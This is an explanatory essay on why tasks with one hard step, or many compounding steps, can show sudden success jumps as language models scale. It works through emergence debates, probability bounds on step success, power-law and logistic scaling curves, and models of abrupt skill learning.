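# Weakest-link steps and sharp capability thresholds as AI models scale

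## What does it mean for one step to decide a whole task?

Many of the jobs that people give to language models consist of several steps, all of which have to go right. To fix a bug in a software project, for example, a model downloads the code, installs the libraries it needs, runs the tests, reproduces the reported fault, opens the relevant file, finds the cause, edits the code, runs the tests again, writes a note on the change and submits it. Finding the cause is hard. The other nine steps are routine, but a wrong diagnosis makes them worthless. Even if a model almost never fails at those nine, it will fix the bug in slightly under one attempt in five if it finds the cause in only one attempt in five.

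Such tasks make it hard to forecast what larger models will do. If the next model finds the cause four times out of five, up from about one in five, success on the whole task roughly quadruples, even though only one of the ten steps has improved. Other tasks have no such step and fail because each of many steps occasionally goes wrong, and these small chances of failure compound. Both kinds of task can produce the same overall results, with one model nearly always failing and a larger one usually succeeding.

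### Steps, success and scale

A *step* is one part of a task that has to go right for the whole task to succeed. It can be an action, as in the bug example, a single digit of a sum, or the use of a skill. The success rate of step i, written pᵢ, is the share of attempts in which the model gets that step right. Where one step builds on another, an error in the first should not also count against the second. In the bug example, an edit is therefore right if it faithfully carries out the diagnosis, even a mistaken one.

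*End-to-end success* is the share of attempts in which the model completes every required step. *Partial credit* is the share of steps the model completes, whether or not it finishes the task. The *limiting step* is the required step with the lowest success rate for a given model, and a *weakest-link task* is one whose end-to-end success is close to the success rate of its limiting step. Both of these last two terms depend on the model as well as the task, because a stronger model may complete the diagnosis reliably and fail most often at another step.

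*Scale* means either a model's size, which is its number of parameters (the values that training sets), or its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, in FLOPs. Graphs of performance against scale usually plot scale on a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor. The distance from 10²¹ to 10²² FLOPs is the same as from 10²² to 10²³, although the second increase adds ten times as much compute. A rise that looks like a cliff on such a graph may therefore span a doubling or tripling of training compute, and many models of intermediate scale could have been trained in that range but weren't.

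### Sudden jumps and the argument over scoring

The standard term for such sharp jumps comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They concluded that such an ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. On their graphs, performance stays near chance up to some critical scale and then climbs well above it. One example is three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family, scored close to zero on these problems across several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA family jumped at about 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters. GPT-3 managed four- and five-digit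 addition and subtraction only at 175 billion parameters.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* considers whether the scoring method could explain sudden jumps in performance. If a test counts a long answer only when all of it is right, gradual gains in the parts may not show in the score until they add up. On six tasks, the paper also measured cross-entropy loss, which reflects how much probability a model gives to the correct text. The loss was already improving in small models whose scores had not moved. The paper still treats scoring as at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appear in classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. On a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, neither GPT-3 nor DeepMind's Chinchilla beat chance at any size, but Google's PaLM did at 540 billion parameters.

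A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) developed the objection into a full alternative account. It assumes that a model's chance of getting one token right (a token is the unit of text a model produces at a time, here roughly a digit) rises smoothly with its size N, for instance as exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that the chance approaches 1 in large models. The score on a test that requires L correct tokens in a row is then about that chance to the power L. If the chance per digit rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score on a five-digit answer rises from 0.03 to 0.59, but the average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 0.5, in proportion to the improvement per digit.

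They tested this on the GPT-3 family, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump disappeared when they replaced accuracy with the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. When they enlarged the test set, even the small models scored above chance on plain accuracy, at rates too low for a small test to detect. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer at about the rate the power law implies. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple choice, which both score each answer 1 or 0. Despite the paper's title, they argued only that some reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of score, and said that language models may still have emergent abilities.

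The formula raises a single number to a power, so it assumes that every token is equally hard and every error is independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that neither is true. In 37 × 48 = 1,776, for example, the last digit depends only on 7 × 8, while the hundreds digit depends on all four partial products and the carries between them. A model could be near-perfect on the final 6 and poor on the first 7. The formula describes how small, equally likely errors accumulate, so it can't represent one step being harder than the others.

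Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post on the dispute, accepts the analysis but denies that all emergence is a mirage. It compares a model to an athlete in training. The height she can jump grows smoothly, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply over a short period. Much real work, especially reasoning, is a series of such hurdles, and one failure can throw off everything after it. The post adds that people often do not know how to split a task into simpler, predictable parts until somebody has solved it. This second point is the bigger problem for forecasters, because a smooth measure of progress is of little help if nobody can say in advance what to measure. For the bug, all-or-nothing scoring is also hardly an arbitrary choice, since the user wants a program that works.

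Researchers still disagree about what "emergence" means. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out that the debate over jumps has relied entirely on benchmark curves. They favour a stricter test, which requires a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the ability. By their account, most of the 137 abilities Wei catalogued have not been tested this way. A looser definition is enough for the question of limiting steps. Under that definition, an ability is emergent if performance is near zero or at chance in smaller models and then rises steeply in larger ones.

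### Two rules for combining steps

How does end-to-end success depend on the steps? Two simple rules give different answers.

Under the *multiplicative rule* it is the product of the step success rates:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This holds when the steps fail independently of one another. Under the *minimum rule* it equals the lowest rate:

P = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

For a single attempt, the product and minimum rules always agree. If each step scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, both rules give 1 when every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. The rules can differ only in averages over many attempts, where the difference depends on whether different steps fail on the same attempts.

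If a task has ten steps, each with a success rate of 0.9, the product of the rates is 0.35 and the minimum is 0.9. The model would therefore fail about two times in three under the product rule, but only one time in ten under the minimum rule. In the bug example, nine steps have a success rate of 0.99 and the diagnosis has a rate of 0.2. The product is then 0.18 and the minimum is 0.2, a difference that would be hard to detect with an ordinary test set.

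So the rules nearly agree when one step is far behind the rest, but only if the other rates multiply to nearly 1. The product divided by the minimum equals the product of all the other rates, which is 0.91 in the bug example. With the diagnosis at 0.2 and the other nine steps at 0.9, the product drops to 0.08, well under half the minimum. Adding more steps has the same effect, and ninety-nine routine steps at 0.99 with one at 0.2 give 0.07. All these values look alike near the bottom of a graph that runs from 0 to 1, but a forecaster who took 0.2 as the end-to-end rate would overestimate it by a factor of two or three.

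The product of the steps' success rates always equals the end-to-end success rate if each step's rate is measured only among attempts in which every earlier step went right. This follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds however the steps depend on each other, so a team that measures its steps this way learns nothing about whether they are independent. The multiplicative rule is an empirical claim only if each rate comes from all the attempts, for example because the team gives the model a correct diagnosis in every case and then checks the edit.

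### The range that step rates allow

Without any assumption about dependence, the step rates still confine end-to-end success to a range:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The number of runs that complete the whole task can't exceed the number that pass the hardest step, because every successful run must pass that step. The two numbers are equal exactly when every run that passes the hardest step also passes all the others, and this is the condition for the minimum rule. The other steps can still fail often, as long as they fail only on runs where the hardest step also fails.

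The success rate is lowest when the steps' failures overlap as little as possible. In 100 attempts at the task with ten steps at 0.9, each step fails in ten. If no two steps fail in the same attempt, all 100 attempts fail, whereas if all ten steps fail in the same ten attempts, the model succeeds in the other 90. The range is much narrower in the bug example. The diagnosis fails in 80 of 100 attempts, and the nine routine steps, with one failure each, can spoil at most nine of the remaining 20, so the model succeeds in 11 to 20.

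| How the failures fall | Ten steps at 0.9 | Nine steps at 0.99, one at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| On different runs as far as possible (lower limit) | 0 | 0.11 |
| Independently (multiplicative rule) | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Only on runs where the hardest step fails too (minimum rule) | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Both limits go back to George Boole and Maurice Fréchet. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) derives them by rearranging the overlaps between events until no further rearrangement helps, and shows that the range cannot be narrowed using the step rates alone. As long as the lower limit is above zero, the gap between the two equals the sum of the failure rates of all the steps except the limiting one. In the bug example, the nine other steps each have a failure rate of 0.01, so the gap is 0.09. When the routine steps rarely fail, it hardly matters to the whole-task success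 rate which attempts they fail on.

When a task's steps are similar in difficulty, it matters a great deal whether they fail independently, and checking that each pair does so is not enough to settle the end-to-end success rate. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) gives a lower limit on that rate when every pair is independent. The limit is never below Fréchet's and can be above it, but it is still zero over a wide range of step success rates, including ten steps at 0.85 each. Every pair of those ten steps could pass the check and end-to-end success could still be as low as zero, whereas full independence would give 0.20.

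### Two routes to a weakest-link task

A task can come close to the minimum rule in two ways. One step may be far harder than the rest, which almost never fail, as in the bug example. Or the steps may have similar success rates but fail on the same runs.

Failures at different steps can easily overlap in the same attempt. If the model misreads the user's report at the start, it may reproduce the wrong fault, open the wrong file and repair something that was never broken. Failures also overlap when test items differ in difficulty, even if the steps within each item are independent. Suppose that fixing a bug takes ten steps, and that half the bugs in a test set are so trivial that the model gets every step right. In the other half, it gets each step right with a probability of 0.8, independently. The average success rate at each step is 0.9, and multiplying these averages gives a whole-task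 success rate of 0.35. The true rate is 0.55, because the failures are concentrated in the hard half. Multiplying averages from a mixed test set therefore tends to underestimate how often a model completes whole tasks.

The two routes call for different remedies. Where there is a gap between the hardest step and the rest, improving that step raises the success rate of the whole task almost one for one, until the step catches up with the others. Once all ten steps are at 0.99, the minimum is 0.99 but the product is 0.90, and most of the remaining failures may come from the other nine steps. Where failures overlap, the limiting step may have only a slightly lower success rate than the others, and training the model on that step alone would achieve very little. The remedy is to fix whatever makes the steps fail together, such as the misreading of the report. Experiments are needed to determine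 how often language models' failures overlap in this way, and how steeply success would rise with scale under each rule.

### Older versions of both rules

The minimum rule has a precedent in agriculture. Carl Sprengel in 1840, and Justus von Liebig after him, held that the nutrient in shortest supply limits a crop's growth, so adding more of a plentiful nutrient does nothing. The usual illustration is a barrel with staves of unequal length, which can be filled only to the top of the shortest stave. But Liebig's law is about quantities in a single field, and it applies to success rates only under the condition on shared failures above. Engineers who work with failure probabilities have mostly multiplied reliabilities instead. Lusser's law, named after the engineer Robert Lusser, says that the reliability of a chain of independent components is the product of their reliabilities, which makes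 the chain less reliable than its least reliable component.

Economists know the multiplicative model from Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the temperature at launch. Kremer's model multiplies skill across all tasks rather than taking the lowest, although the Challenger example suggests a weakest link. In the model, making a good takes n tasks, and each worker has a skill q, the share of the good's full value that survives that worker's task on average. A q of 0.95 can describe someone who ruins one item in twenty or someone who always takes 5% off the value. Mistakes are independent, and expected output is proportional to the product of all the q's. A firm cannot make up for one poor worker by hiring two of them. Small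 differences in skill compound over many tasks. Ten workers at 0.95 preserve 60% of the value, while ten at 0.9 preserve only 35%.

Kremer derives from the multiplication that firms will group workers of similar skill, since a better worker adds more when their colleagues are already good. The bug example works the same way. Under the multiplicative rule, raising the diagnosis step's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.18 to end-to-end success if each of the nine routine steps has a 0.99 chance of success, but 0.08 if each has a 0.9 chance. Under Liebig's rule, it adds 0.2 in both cases, and improving any routine step adds nothing.

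## Does a limiting step make success rise more sharply with scale?

Having one hard step does not by itself make success on a task rise more sharply with scale. If all steps improve with scale in the same way, going from failure to success takes at least as large an increase in model size when a task depends on a single step as when it has many equally hard steps. When one hard step limits a task, the task's success rate rises abruptly only if the success rate on that step does.

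A rise in success is sharp if it has a small *transition width*, the distance on the logarithmic scale axis over which success goes from 10% to 90%. The widths below are in natural-log units of model size, so one unit is about a 2.7-fold increase and 2.3 units are about a tenfold increase. The widths and worked examples are new calculations, not published results.

### Steps that follow a power law

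Suppose that a step's success rate p depends on model size N as

p = exp(−cN^(−a))

where c and a are positive constants. A larger c means a harder step, and a larger a means that the step improves faster as models grow. This is the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues assumed for a single token, written slightly differently. It is easiest to read through the quantity −ln p, which can be called the step's error term. When failures are rare, the error term nearly equals the failure rate (at a success rate of 0.99 it is 0.01005). Under the formula it equals cN^(−a), so it shrinks by the same proportion every time N doubles. With a = 1, each doubling halves it.

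When steps fail independently, their success rates multiply and their error terms therefore add. A task with n equal steps has the success rate

P = exp(−ncN^(−a))

P is 0.1 when the task's error term is ln 10, or 2.303, and 0.9 when it is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. The error term has to shrink by a factor of 21.9 in between. Since it is proportional to N^(−a), this takes an increase in ln N of

ln(21.9)/a = 3.08/a

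The number of steps affects only where the transition happens, because multiplying c by n moves the curve right by ln(n)/a without changing its shape. With a = 1, success on a single step rises from 10% to 90% as models grow 22-fold. A ten-step task needs models ten times larger to reach any given success rate, but its success also rises from 10% to 90% over 22-fold growth.

This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 per digit lifted the score on a five-digit answer from 0.03 to 0.59, because that example compared the score with per-digit success rather than with scale. For a ten-step task to rise from 10% to 90%, each step has to rise from 79% to 99%. This cuts the step's failure rate from 21% to 1%, which under the power law takes as much growth in scale as lifting a single step from 10% to 90%. For a hundred-step task to make the same rise, each step has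 to go only from 97.7% to 99.9%, but this takes the same growth in scale.

*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) uses the equal-steps formula to explain emergence. It counts a task as solved if every token of the correct answer is among the model's k most likely candidates, and assumes that tokens are independent and equally hard. The error term is proportional to the number of tokens times a power of model size, and success follows an S-shaped curve. The paper concludes that "emergence follows directly from smooth microscopic scaling". But success on a single token already follows an S-shaped curve of the same width. Longer answers shift the curve towards larger models, which can explain why small models score near zero, but they don't make it steeper.

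The steps don't even have to be equally hard for this result. If they share the exponent a but differ in c, the task's success rate is

P = exp(−(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)N^(−a))

The success curve depends only on the sum. If a task with ten equal steps has the same sum as a task where one hard step accounts for 99.9% of it, their curves are identical at every model size. The two tasks could not be distinguished using end-to-end success data alone, however much was collected.

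In *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained language models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and estimated their success rates by sampling many answers to each question. On one easy problem from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, success rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the model with 1.5 billion parameters. A least-squares fit to the six models listed gives an exponent of about 0.8, so the transition width is 3.8 units, or nearly fifty-fold growth in model size. A task made of ten independent steps like this one would need models about 18 times larger, but going from 10% to 90% success would still take nearly fifty-fold growth.

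The formula predicts accuracy on whole benchmarks fairly well. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted the same curve to accuracy on twelve benchmarks, using training compute in place of model size and correcting for guessing on multiple-choice tests. They used models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 for a more flexible curve. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps.

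A benchmark's accuracy is an average over many problems, though, and a good fit to the average doesn't establish that any single problem or step follows the curve. Krajewski and colleagues say that they have no mechanism to explain the formula and that composite tasks, or tasks with a threshold, can look step-like. The exponent may also change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, treats power laws for a model's loss as local descriptions whose slope can differ between regimes. If a step's exponent rises partway through its transition, its success rate climbs faster than the early data suggest.

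### Steps that follow a logistic curve

Test designers often use another curve, the logistic, which gives a slightly different answer. With x for ln N, a step's success rate is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − b)))

where b is the point at which the model succeeds half the time and k is the slope. A single step reaches 10% at 2.20/k below b and 90% at 2.20/k above it, so its transition width is 4.39/k. In a task with ten equal steps, each step again has to go from 79% to 99%. On the logistic curve, this takes k(x − b) from 1.35 to 4.55, a width of 3.20/k.

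| Equal, independent steps | Width, power-law steps | Width, logistic steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.08/a | 4.39/k |
| 2 | 3.08/a | 3.69/k |
| 10 | 3.08/a | 3.20/k |
| 100 | 3.08/a | 3.10/k |

Compounding sharpens the rise here, but only up to a limit. The width for ten steps is 27% smaller than for one, and adding more steps never brings it below 3.08/k. The width shrinks because a long task goes through its transition when each step is already near the top of its own curve, past the slow start at the bottom. Near the top, the failure rate of a logistic step falls almost exactly as a power law with exponent k, which is why the two columns converge.

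With logistic steps, a limiting step makes success rise less sharply than compounding does. If nine steps almost never fail and the tenth is hard, the whole task has a width of about 4.39/k, compared with 3.20/k for ten equal steps of the same slope. The hard step would need a slope 37% steeper to match the ten equal steps. That is quite possible, because steps that require different skills need not improve at the same rate.

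Overlapping failures don't sharpen the rise either. If ten equal logistic steps always fail on the same attempts, the minimum rule holds, and the task has the same success rate as any one step and the same width of 4.39/k. More generally, under the minimum rule, the task reaches 10% success at the same scale as the last step to get there, and it can't reach 90% before that step does. Its transition is therefore at least as wide as that step's.

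### Why the rise looks so sudden

Tasks with a limiting step can seem to switch on suddenly, even though the step adds no steepness. Much of this impression comes from comparing end-to-end success with progress on the separate steps. For example, a task might have ten independent logistic steps, all with slope k = 4, whose difficulties b are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. Ability is a position on the logarithmic scale axis, where one unit can stand for any fixed multiplication of model size or compute.

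| Ability | Average partial credit | Success on the hardest step | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 75% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| 8 | 85% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 95% | 50% | 49% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 98% | 98% |

From ability 8 to ability 9, average partial credit rises from 85% to 95%, about as much as over each of the previous units, while end-to-end success rises from 0.9% to 49%. The task's transition width is 1.07 units, almost the same as the 1.10 of the hardest step alone. A task with ten *equally* hard steps of the same slope would have a width of 0.80, so success rises less sharply on this task than on that one, even though it seems to switch on suddenly.

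Spreading out the steps' difficulties mainly slows the rise in partial credit. With difficulties spread from 0 to 9, the steps come within reach one at a time, so average partial credit needs 8.0 units to climb from 10% to 90%, while end-to-end success needs only about 1 unit. If all ten steps were equally hard, partial credit would make the same climb in 1.10 units and end-to-end success in 0.80, so success would not appear to jump much compared with partial credit.

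The spread in difficulty also keeps end-to-end success low while partial credit is high. Ten independent steps that each succeed 85% of the time give an end-to-end success rate of 20%. The staggered task has the same average partial credit, but its end-to-end success rate is 0.9%. For a given average, the product of the step rates is greatest when the rates are all equal, so any spread lowers it.

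Gaps in scale between models make the jump look even larger. Suppose a unit of ability represents a tenfold increase in compute, and a developer trains one model per unit. On a test with 100 questions, the model at ability 7 would almost certainly score zero, the model at ability 8 would usually score zero or one, and the model at ability 9 would get about half the questions right. A chart of these results would show a flat line and then a jump, even though the success rate on every step of the task rose along the same smooth curve.

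### Emergence as accelerating growth

Hu and colleagues reached a more surprising conclusion about tasks with many steps, using a definition of emergence that has nothing to do with width. They take the logarithm of the error term:

F = ln(−ln P)

If a task follows the power law, F equals ln c − a ln N. Plotted against ln N, it is a straight line that slopes downwards, and the steepness of the line is the exponent a, which they call the growth speed. They use the straight line as the dividing line between three kinds of task:

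- If F is a straight line, growth follows the scaling law and its speed is constant.
- If F is convex, so that the downward slope flattens out, growth slows down as models get larger.
- If F is concave, so that the downward slope gets steeper, growth speeds up. Only these tasks count as emergent.

The words "convex" and "concave" apply only to this transformed curve. On an ordinary graph of success against the logarithm of model size, all three kinds of task can produce an S-shaped curve. A later version of the paper, from 2024, uses the narrower name "accelerated emergence" for the third kind and keeps the theorems described below.

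### Why multi-step tasks slow down

They show in Theorem 2 that F is convex if every step follows the power law and the task's success rate is the product of the steps' success rates. So by their definition, having several steps is not enough to make a task emergent.

The proof is short. Write t for ln N. The error term of step i is cᵢe^(−aᵢt), and the error term of the whole task is the sum of these. Let wᵢ be step i's share of that sum, so that the shares add up to 1. Differentiating F once with respect to t gives

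F′ = −(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

The growth speed of the task is thus a weighted average of the growth speeds of its steps, and the steps that cause most of the remaining failures weigh the most. Differentiating again gives

F″ = (w₁a₁² + … + wₙaₙ²) − (w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ)²

The right-hand side is the variance of the exponents under the weights wᵢ. A variance is never negative, so F is convex. The variance is zero only if all the exponents are equal, and then F is a straight line. Hu and colleagues prove the same result with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

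As models grow, the steps with large exponents soon stop failing, and the steps with small exponents account for a growing share of the remaining failures. The average exponent therefore falls towards the smallest one. Consider a task with two steps. One almost always fails at first but improves fast (c = 4, a = 1), and the other starts out better but improves slowly (c = 1, a = 0.25).

| Model size, relative to the smallest | Fast-improving step | Slow-improving step | Whole task | Growth speed |
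|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 67% | 57% | 38% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 96% | 73% | 70% | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 84% | 83% | 0.27 |

The fast-improving step is the limiting one in the smallest model, and the slow-improving step is the limiting one in every larger model. A straight line through F for the first two models would predict 83% success at size 100 and 96% at size 1,000, but the true figures are 70% and 83%. The forecast is too high because the early growth came mostly from the fast-improving step, which could add little more.

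F has to fall by 3.08 for success to rise from 10% to 90%, so the transition width is 3.08 divided by the average rate at which F falls. That average can't exceed the largest exponent among the steps. Success on a task with any number of power-law steps therefore never rises more sharply than it would with the fastest-improving step alone. In the two-step example, the rise from 10% to 90% would take a 22-fold increase in model size with only the fast step, but takes about a 3,100-fold increase with both.

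Hu and colleagues found that individual test questions improve at different rates with scale. The easy HumanEval problem has an exponent of about 0.8. On a harder one, the model with 1.5 billion parameters still succeeded only 0.8% of the time, and the three non-zero results imply an exponent of about 0.4. That estimate is very rough because the lowest of the three rates amounts to one success in 1,600 attempts. The two problems are also separate questions rather than steps of one task.

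The theorem also covers a step that never improves, by giving it an exponent of zero. That step's error term stays constant while the others shrink, so end-to-end success levels off below 100%. Hu and colleagues rule this out when deriving their formula for a single task by assuming that a strong enough model could get every token right. In practice, some test questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer recorded. Krajewski and colleagues allow for such questions with a version of their formula that has a ceiling below 100%.

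### The minimum rule slows down too

Theorem 2 is about the multiplicative rule. Replacing it with the minimum rule doesn't rescue the idea that a weak link causes acceleration. The step with the lowest success rate has the largest error term, so under the minimum rule

F = max(ln c₁ − a₁t, …, ln cₙ − aₙt)

Each expression in the brackets is a straight line, and the maximum of several straight lines is always convex. F follows one line while the same step is the weakest link and moves to a flatter line when another step replaces it, so growth is steady between these changes and slows abruptly at each one.

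The two rules also differ by only a limited amount on this scale. The sum of n error terms is between 1 and n times the largest term, so F is between 0 and ln n higher under the multiplicative rule than under the minimum rule, at every model size. Slowing growth is evidence that the steps improve at different rates, but a forecaster can learn little from it about which rule applies.

### Tasks with several possible routes

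If needing every step slows the growth of success with scale, having several ways to solve the task could speed it up. Hu and colleagues propose that a model may contain several circuits (parts of the network that each carry out some procedure), any one of which can solve the task. They borrow the idea from an explanation of grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples later learns the general rule. According to that explanation, a circuit that generalises becomes more efficient than the one that memorises.

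Their Theorem 3 supposes that each circuit follows the power law and that the task's success rate is the highest of the circuits' success rates. The best circuit has the smallest error term, so

F = min(ln c₁ − a₁t, …, ln cₙ − aₙt)

The minimum of several straight lines is always concave, and growth speeds up whenever a faster-improving circuit overtakes the one that was ahead. The theorem's text uses the term "majority voting" for this, but the formula takes the single best circuit. The formula also leaves out the extra chance of success when one circuit works on an attempt where another fails. Growth still speeds up when that chance is included. For example, if two equally good circuits succeed independently and either one is enough, the growth speed rises from a in small models towards 2a in large ones.

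The two curves from the last table give the opposite result if they describe alternative routes to the same answer. The slow-improving route is better up to a relative size of about 6, so a forecaster with only models up to that size would see steady growth with an exponent of 0.25 and predict 73% at size 100. The true figure would be 96%, because the other route takes over. Hu and colleagues draw the same lesson for safety, warning that a stronger and still unknown circuit may come to govern a task when models get large enough. End-to-end results would not reveal that circuit before then.

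The evidence that this happens in language models is thin. It comes from BIG-Bench tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting dates in an odd format, with 20 test questions each. F was concave on five of the eight tasks. On one task about reversing letters, growth slowed slightly, which they tentatively attribute to the task's several steps. To test the circuit hypothesis, they fitted a weighted combination of two circuits to the results, and it matched the data more closely than a straight line did. A closer fit was to be expected, though, because the curve has four adjustable constants, the line has two, and there were only seven model sizes. They call their validation "superficial" and say that they do not know whether the mechanism is real.

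### Two different things called emergence

Hu and colleagues present Theorem 2 as a refutation of the hypothesis that multi-step reasoning causes emergence, which they attribute to Wei and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues, among others. The theorem refutes the hypothesis only under their definition of emergence. In the everyday sense of low scores followed by a steep rise, a product of power-law steps can easily be emergent. When the error terms are large, the product stays close to zero over a long range of model sizes and then climbs.

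Their own results include tasks that are emergent in one sense but not the other. Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task in which the model names a film from a string of emojis, is a standard example of an emergent ability, but it isn't emergent by their definition because its F is close to a straight line. The date-rewriting task is emergent by their definition, although success on it improved smoothly from the smallest model onwards.

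The definition also depends heavily on using the power law as the dividing line. A single logistic step has a concave F, with a growth speed of 0.25k when it succeeds 2% of the time, 0.72k at 50% and 0.99k at 98%. It therefore counts as emergent, whereas a single power-law step does not, even though the logistic step has the wider transition when k equals a. Theorem 2 does not apply to logistic steps, and the staggered task with ten of them is emergent too. As ability rises from 7 to 10, its F falls by 1.0, then 1.9, then 3.7. In log-odds (the logarithm of successes divided by failures), growth on the same task slows, with gains of 8.0, 4.7 and 4.0. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on the measurement scale, so calling a task emergent means little without an argument for using a particular scale.

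What the proof does establish, for any kind of step, is where acceleration on Hu's scale could come from when steps fail independently. Let fᵢ be the value of F for step i alone. The same two differentiations then give

F″ = (w₁f₁″ + … + wₙfₙ″) + (variance of the steps' growth speeds)

The variance can only slow growth, so growth on the whole task can accelerate only if growth on at least one step accelerates by enough to outweigh it. When a single limiting step causes nearly all the failures, its weight is close to 1 and the variance is usually close to zero, so the whole task's curve bends almost exactly as that step's curve does.

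## Why might the hardest step itself appear abruptly?

When one step causes nearly all of a task's failures, success on the task can jump only if success on that step also jumps. This can happen when a faster-improving method for the step overtakes an older one, but most other explanations concern how models first learn a skill. Researchers have tested these explanations mainly on small networks using toy tasks, which are artificial puzzles whose exact solutions are known. There is less evidence from language models, and most of it comes from small ones.

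Success may jump during training, between two checkpoints of one model (copies saved at different times), or across model sizes, when researchers compare finished models. A jump during training can cause a jump across sizes. Suppose that every model trains for 100,000 updates (adjustments of the parameters), and that a skill takes 150,000 updates to appear in a small model but 70,000 in a large one. Among the finished models, only the large one has the skill, although the small one would have acquired it with longer training.

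### Skills that models learn whole

A language model's average loss falls smoothly as models grow, yet some abilities appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain both observations by assuming that knowledge comes in indivisible units, such as a fact or a procedure, and that a network has either learned a given unit or not. Networks learn the most useful units first, and the frequency with which predictions need them follows a power law. The k-th most useful skill matters for a share

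pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

of all predictions, where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its size. If every skill also needs the same number of relevant examples, τ, the network needs about τ/pₖ training examples to learn skill k.

With α = 1 and τ = 1,000, skill 1 takes about 1,600 training examples to learn, skill 10 about 160,000 and skill 40 about 2.6 million. A task might require skills 3, 10 and 40. A network that has learned only the first two fails every time, then succeeds every time once it learns skill 40. Each step's success rate is either 0 or 1 here, so the two rules agree and the rise is instantaneous. The average over all predictions barely changes, because learning skill 40 reduces the share of predictions that need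 a missing skill only from 1.54% to 1.50%.

The original model does not include this all-or-nothing task. Michaud and colleagues assume that when a prediction draws on several skills, each skill lowers the loss separately.

A benchmark with many different items smooths out the jumps. If each item needs five skills, drawn at random with the probabilities above, a network with only the first skill passes 8% of the items, one with the first ten passes 74%, and one with the first 29 passes 90%. Average accuracy rises gradually over a 29-fold increase in network size, although each item goes from failed to passed at one exact size.

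Michaud and colleagues tested their model on a toy dataset that mixes 500 puzzles. Each puzzle is a *sparse parity* problem, in which the network receives a string of 100 bits and must determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is odd or even. Extra bits indicate which puzzle applies, and some puzzles come up far more often than others. As the networks grew or received more data, the average loss fell as a power law, but each puzzle went from unsolved to solved at its own scale, roughly in order of frequency. The pattern was noisier across network sizes than across amounts of data, possibly because a network's random starting parameters influence which puzzles it learns.

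Results for language models were more mixed. Michaud and colleagues examined the openly available Pythia models, at sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens of text. Loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but loss on most tokens improved at several. Many small skills that each add a little could produce that pattern, but so could skills that improve gradually, so the result doesn't establish that language models learn each skill all at once.

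### Why learning can stall before it takes off

The quantization model assumes that networks learn each skill abruptly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive the abruptness from the layered structure of networks. In their model, the strength of a skill is the product of two parameters, one in each layer. Each parameter grows at a rate proportional to the size of the other and to the remaining error. When both start near zero, neither can grow quickly, but growth in one speeds up the other. Write r for the skill's strength as a share of its final value, r₀ for its starting value and t for the number of updates. Then

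r = 1/(1 + (1/r₀ − 1)e^(−λt))

where the rate λ is proportional to how often the skill comes up in the training data.

This is a logistic curve in training time. If r₀ is 0.001, the skill reaches 10% of its final strength after 4.7/λ updates and 90% after 9.1/λ, so the rise takes slightly less than a doubling of training time. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, compare this with a model with only one layer of parameters, whose curve is r = 1 − e^(−λt). That curve starts to rise immediately, but going from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold increase in training time. The second layer adds a long plateau followed by a much sharper rise.

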